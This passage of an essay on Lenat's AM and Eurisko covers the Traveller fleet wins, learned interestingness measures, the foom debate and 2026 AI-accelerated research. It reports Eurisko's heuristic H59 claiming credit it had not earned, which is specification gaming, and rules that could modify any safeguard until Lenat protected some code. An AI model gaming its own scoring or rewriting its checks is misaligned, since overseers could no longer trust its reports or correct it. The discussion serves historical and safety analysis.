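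The rerun shows that the recovered Eurisko is complete enough to run. The instructions explain how to load the program and how much it should print, but they include no record of anything it discovered. No one has documented a new run of AM either. In *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*, white-flame warns that one of AM's main files is much newer than the others, so a working copy may need an older version of it. Stanford also holds a printout of AM's code from December 1975, *AM coding in Interlisp*, which could help sort out the versions. The University of Texas at Austin's *am-utexas*, a version of AM that Bruce Porter's group rewrote in the language Prolog, is a substitute, but a rewritten program cannot show which details of the original mattered.

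Researchers could now try to address Ritchie and Hanna's criticisms by experiment, for example by removing heuristics from Eurisko one at a time. They would first have to separate what Lenat supplied from what the program added, because an archived copy may contain concepts from earlier runs.

### Learned measures of interest

In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested one part of the problem with much better controls. They built FERMAT, an environment in which a program creates definitions and conjectures and sends the conjectures to an automatic prover. They fixed the language and the rules for creating concepts, nine for definitions and four for conjectures, and varied the measure of interest that decides which concepts to develop.

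They scored each measure by counting how many items on a list of textbook mathematics the program rediscovered in 60 seconds. The list for number theory had 180 items. The program started either with only zero, equality and "the next number", or with basic arithmetic supplied. Another test used arithmetic in a finite system of 27 elements and had its own list of 67 items.

| Measure of interest | From zero and "next number" | From basic arithmetic | Finite system |
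|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Best hand-written measure | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| FunSearch | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

The best hand-written measure gave higher scores to concepts that took fewer steps to construct. In FunSearch, a language model repeatedly rewrites the most successful measures found so far. EvoAbstract, the new method, also collects useful pieces of these measures in a library. The two methods did about equally well, given how much the scores varied between runs.

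Starting from basic arithmetic, and with everything else fixed, the program found about five times as much when it used a better measure of interest as when it chose at random. This is strong evidence that selection heuristics matter, and it counts against the broadest form of Dietterich's hypothesis, at least when time is short. It does not test Lenat and Brown's claim about LISP, because the language never changed. The program also did not learn new rules for creating concepts, which Tsoukalas and colleagues list as an open problem.

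The learned measures also had help that AM's runs did not. The search kept the measures that rediscovered the most items on the list, and the final scores were based on the same list. So the experiment shows that good measures exist and that a search can find them when it is given the answers. Lenat may have done something similar by hand when he revised AM between runs.

Even with better selection, the program still had difficulty going further. By the time it discovered primes, it had usually accumulated so many other concepts that it struggled to do anything useful with them. It also overrated equality, which it needed at the start, and later produced redundant statements about it.

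Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, tested whether simple measures match what mathematicians value. The study tried to predict which theorems in Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics, contributors had marked as main results. A weighted combination of features, such as the length of the statement and how many layers of earlier results lie beneath it, ranked a marked theorem above an unmarked one from the same field in 78% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The best single feature reached about 73%. A language model given only the statements reached 76%, and combining it with the weighted features raised this to 81%. Adding how often later proofs used a theorem did not improve the predictions.

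These results make AM's approach to taste look more reasonable, since about 15 crude features can apparently capture a fair amount of it before anyone knows what a theorem will be good for. But the theorems Gangloff tested were ones people had already thought worth stating and proving, and several of the useful features came from the proofs. AM had no proofs and had to find its few good concepts among many that no mathematician would have written down.

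## Eurisko as an example in writing about AI risk

### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko became famous by winning a war game. In Trillion Credit Squadron, a version of the science-fiction game Traveller, each player spends an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships, which then fights the other players' fleets. The designs decide most battles, so a program could do well without being good at tactics. There are far too many possible designs to try them all. By Lenat's count, a ship had about 50 parameters with about ten values each, and a fleet could include up to 100 different ships.

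Lenat described the game to Eurisko in 146 concepts, such as Armor and MesonGun. He entered the concept for energy guns on June 4, 1981, a month before the national tournament in San Mateo, California. Nobody connected with the program had played the game.

Lenat gave Eurisko a starting fleet of twenty large ships with one huge gun each. Eurisko randomly changed the number, size and weapons of the ships, threw out illegal designs, and simulated a battle between the new fleet and the old one. It listed the differences between the two fleets and wrote several rules, any of which would have favoured the winner. It tested these rules on earlier battles. If more than one passed, it designed fleets that followed one rule and broke the others, and simulated more battles. The surviving rules guided its later changes, which became less and less random.

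The journalist George Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reported some 10,000 battles. Lenat wrote that a battle took between 2 and 30 minutes and that the work had used 1,300 hours of computer time by 1982. For 10,000 battles, those hours would allow about eight minutes each, which is within Lenat's range.

The winning fleet had 96 ships. Of these, 75 were slow and heavily armoured, with many small missile weapons. Most opponents brought about 20 ships with little armour and one huge gun each. The game's designers had themselves concluded from a computer model that about 20 giant ships were best. Lenat described how a typical battle went:

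| | Opponent's ships | Eurisko's ships |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 96 |
| After one exchange of fire | 15 | 81 |
| After two | 11 | 70 |
| After four | 1 | 46 |

Eurisko lost 50 ships in these four exchanges and destroyed 19, or about 2.6 lost for each one destroyed. But it had started with nearly five times as many ships as its opponent, so it could lose ships at that rate and still win. It destroyed the rest of the opponent's fleet in the fifth exchange.

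The fleet also had a few odd ships. In one simulated battle, the only survivor of a terrible fleet was a lifeboat, because it was too small and agile to hit. Eurisko added a rule to include such a ship. It then looked for a design that could destroy one, in case an opponent included one too, and found a slow, unarmoured ship with the best possible guidance computer and a single enormous weapon.

In the final, Lenat explained to his opponent what the tiny ship was for. If Eurisko was losing, it could leave only that ship at the front, repair all the others behind it and restart the battle, as often as necessary. The opponent did a few calculations and surrendered.

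Eurisko found other loopholes of this kind. Under the rules, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Lenat doubted that much of this would apply to real navies.

For 1982 the organizers banned repairs and made other changes, and Lenat told Johnson that they announced the final rules only a week or so before the tournament. The changes made many of Eurisko's designs illegal or useless. But it still had a general rule from the first year, that the best design is usually nearly extreme, such as 96 ships when the limit is 100. With this rule it quickly designed a useful ship with almost no defences. Most of the new fleet was very fast and had no armour, the reverse of the year before, and Eurisko won again. Lenat was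 looking forward to a third tournament when he wrote his 1983 paper. The organizers then said they would end the event if he entered and won, so he stayed away.

Lenat credited himself with about 60% of the win and Eurisko with about 40%, and thought neither could have won alone. He wrote that the program came up with all the innovative designs and recognized the importance of most of them, while he spotted the rest and removed faulty rules that would have wasted a lot of time. The percentages are his impression, since he did not report what Eurisko achieved when nobody pruned its rules.

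The second win is better evidence than the first that Eurisko had learned something, because a rule from one version of the game helped it in another. It is weaker evidence of self-improvement, because although Eurisko improved the rules that guided its search, Lenat did not report that it improved its method of learning them. He wrote that this method was not new, and that its apparent power came from a representation well suited to rules about ship design. He and Brown made the same argument about AM. In both programs, the representation was partly Lenat's work.

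### The heuristic that took credit

Eurisko also found a loophole in its own scoring. One of the first heuristics it wrote, H59, soon had a Worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat was excited, but when he examined H59 he could not at first see what it was doing so well. It was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a new conjecture with a high Worth. Johnson, who wrote that the heuristic had, in effect, "learned how to cheat", gives a slightly different version, in which it searched the new concepts for those with the highest Worth and put its name in the slot for their creator.

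AI researchers now call this specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of a goal but not its intent. It does not require much intelligence. Eurisko happened to produce a rule that claimed credit it had not earned, and the program's scoring could not detect this. The Traveller fleets are a less clear example. They used the rules in ways the game's designers had not foreseen, but they won the tournament, which was what Lenat wanted.

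H59 was hard to stop because Eurisko's rules had access to all of its code and could have changed any safeguard that Lenat added. He finally put a small amount of code where the rest of the program could not modify it, so Eurisko could no longer change every part of itself. The reference page on Eurisko at LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, compares such heuristics to viruses but unfortunately leaves out the protected code, which is at least as relevant to AI safety as H59's trick.

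Other rules did damage without gaining anything. One, which arose in what Lenat called an "ill-advised experiment", was to delete all heuristics written by the program because they were terrible. That rule was among the first Eurisko deleted, which solved the problem. When Eurisko explored LISP, it found how to overwrite part of the language's basic symbols. This could wreck the system it was running in, and Lenat found it hard to prevent.

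### Yudkowsky and Hanson

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects blog posts from late 2008 in which Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the theory and dangers of advanced AI, argued about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. They called such rapid self-improvement "foom".

Hanson began with Douglas Engelbart, who in the 1960s led a team that built computer tools partly to build better tools. In 1968 they demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet they never became radically more productive than everyone else, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small insights usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AIs should be different.

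Part of Yudkowsky's answer was recursivity, his term for how quickly a system's output becomes an input to its own improvement. He thought this helped explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not.

Eurisko is a harder case for this view. Because it could rewrite its own heuristics, its loop was much tighter than Engelbart's. Yudkowsky considered it perhaps the most sophisticated self-improving AI yet built, but its progress still petered out. He thought its improvements had not led to enough further ones. Each had come from blind mutation or some simple rule, and Eurisko lacked the insight that lets people skip most of a large search.

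Hanson objected that Yudkowsky had passed over Lenat's own theory, which Hanson found plausible, that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Lenat had turned to Cyc for this reason. If the theory is right, self-improvement depends on a large stock of knowledge that takes a long time to build, and one small project is unlikely to quickly get far ahead of everyone else. On Yudkowsky's view, a program with more insight into its own design might keep improving itself past the point where Eurisko stopped.

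Yudkowsky's reading is closer to Lenat and Brown's paper, since they also blamed changes that ignored meaning. Hanson relied on Lenat's later view, which nobody had rigorously tested. Cyc's history does not support the strongest form of that view. But Hanson's broader point, that progress usually requires much accumulated knowledge, does not depend on Cyc.

### The proposal to rebuild Eurisko

Yudkowsky's praise of Eurisko also appears at the start of the LessWrong post *Let’s reimplement EURISKO!* (2009). The post complained that nobody had reproduced the supposed breakthrough, or even seriously tried, and asked whether Eurisko could have been "a gigantic case of Clever Hans". Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from the people around it. The post proposed an open-source version that anyone could run.

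The worry was reasonable, and close to Lenat and Brown's own question about how much of the meaning came from the observer. But the post used their paper only to introduce the program. It included a complaint that the paper did not describe the main loop, but no discussion of their explanation of why the programs had worked. The post's claim that nobody had tried to rebuild Eurisko was also wrong, since Haase had done so in the 1980s, though he worked on mathematics, not fleets.

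Another reader soon put Lenat's longer papers online. One participant spent half an hour with them and still could not identify the main loop. Lenat's 1983 paper does outline it, but Eurisko also chose or assembled a procedure for running its heuristics each time it began a task. Lenat explained this mostly by example, writing that the procedure checked resource limits early if time was short but might skip those checks if the task was vital. Many different programs could fit this description, so a new version that failed would not have shown that Lenat's results were wrong. The recovery of the original code in 2023 has made a fairer test possible.

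Yudkowsky opposed the project and was glad that Lenat had not published the code. He argued that a safe AI must be able to modify itself precisely, which requires a precise theory of how its intelligence works. Eurisko was on a different path, "throwing together whatever works until it gets smart enough to FOOM". He thought Eurisko was only a first step on that path and had not gone far enough to be dangerous.

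Some commenters thought this fear was far-fetched. One pointed to a 2005 paper by leading researchers in which the test was a simulated monkey in a playroom of five squares by five. Another said that something like Eurisko would at least give a second example, besides animal brains, of how improvised intelligence works. One commenter compared improvised AI to sticking feathers on a wing and hoping it would fly, and another replied that people had built working aeroplanes before they had a full theory of flight.

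Lenat's results support the sceptics about Eurisko itself, because a program that introduces bugs whenever it edits its main loop is not close to runaway improvement. But H59 supports Yudkowsky's concern about improvised self-modification, since Lenat did not foresee it and then had trouble stopping it. A later system might also know much more about programming than Eurisko did.

LessWrong's reference page goes further than the 2009 post and calls Eurisko one of the first recursively self-improving systems. Like Lenat and Brown, it explains that progress was slow until Lenat wrote a more concise language for heuristics, but it omits their argument about LISP and mathematics. "Recursively self-improving" is probably too strong. Eurisko wrote some useful heuristics for finding heuristics, but recursive self-improvement means getting better at making improvements, and Lenat published no measurements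 showing that Eurisko's useful discoveries came faster over time.

### AI-accelerated research in 2026

METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI systems, has tried to measure this kind of acceleration. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much Anthropic's models were speeding up the development of new ones. According to Lorica's summary, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks on internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies.

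Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stressed that METR had found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. He wrote that a naive extrapolation suggests full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. That is a better reason than Lenat had for leaving out his code, but it causes the same difficulty for readers.

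Eurisko edited its own rules while it ran, whereas Anthropic's Claude models mostly write code and run experiments that people then use to build the next model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its codebase as of May 2026. It also described a test in which Claude had to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. The best model made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025 and about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

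Much of the 1984 diagnosis therefore does not carry over to language models, because it concerned changes made without much understanding. Claude can use a great deal of knowledge about what code does. When a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude tested one setting after another until it found the debugging option responsible. Eurisko's small edits would have had little chance of fixing such a fault. This gives some support to Hanson's emphasis on knowledge, although language models get most of their knowledge by training on huge amounts of text rather than from people entering it by hand, as in Cyc.

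The idea of a hit rate is still useful. Lenat told Johnson that the share of AM's new concepts that were any good fell from 62.5% to under 10%, and that adding some heuristics raised it only slightly. METR saw no comparable decline at Anthropic, but Lorica notes that much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. A model can try many ideas on such tasks and keep those that work, so success there is weaker evidence about choosing research goals. Anthropic still reported large gaps between Claude and people in choosing those goals in its data to May 2026.

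Lenat had made the related point in 1983 that a discovery program needs to run experiments, but if it runs them only in a simulator, it cannot get beyond the knowledge built into it. Given a simulation of Newton's physics, it might find Newton's laws but not Einstein's. Anthropic's agents can run real experiments on AI models, which is a large advantage, though a small experiment can still mislead. In one project, they looked for ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, but their solution did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

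In the supervision project, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. But Anthropic's figure for Claude's success on its most open-ended coding tasks, 76% in May 2026, comes from a Claude model that judged each session. The figure may be accurate, but a system that helps to score its own progress needs an independent check. In Eurisko's case, Lenat provided that check by reading the code of H59, his best-rated heuristic.
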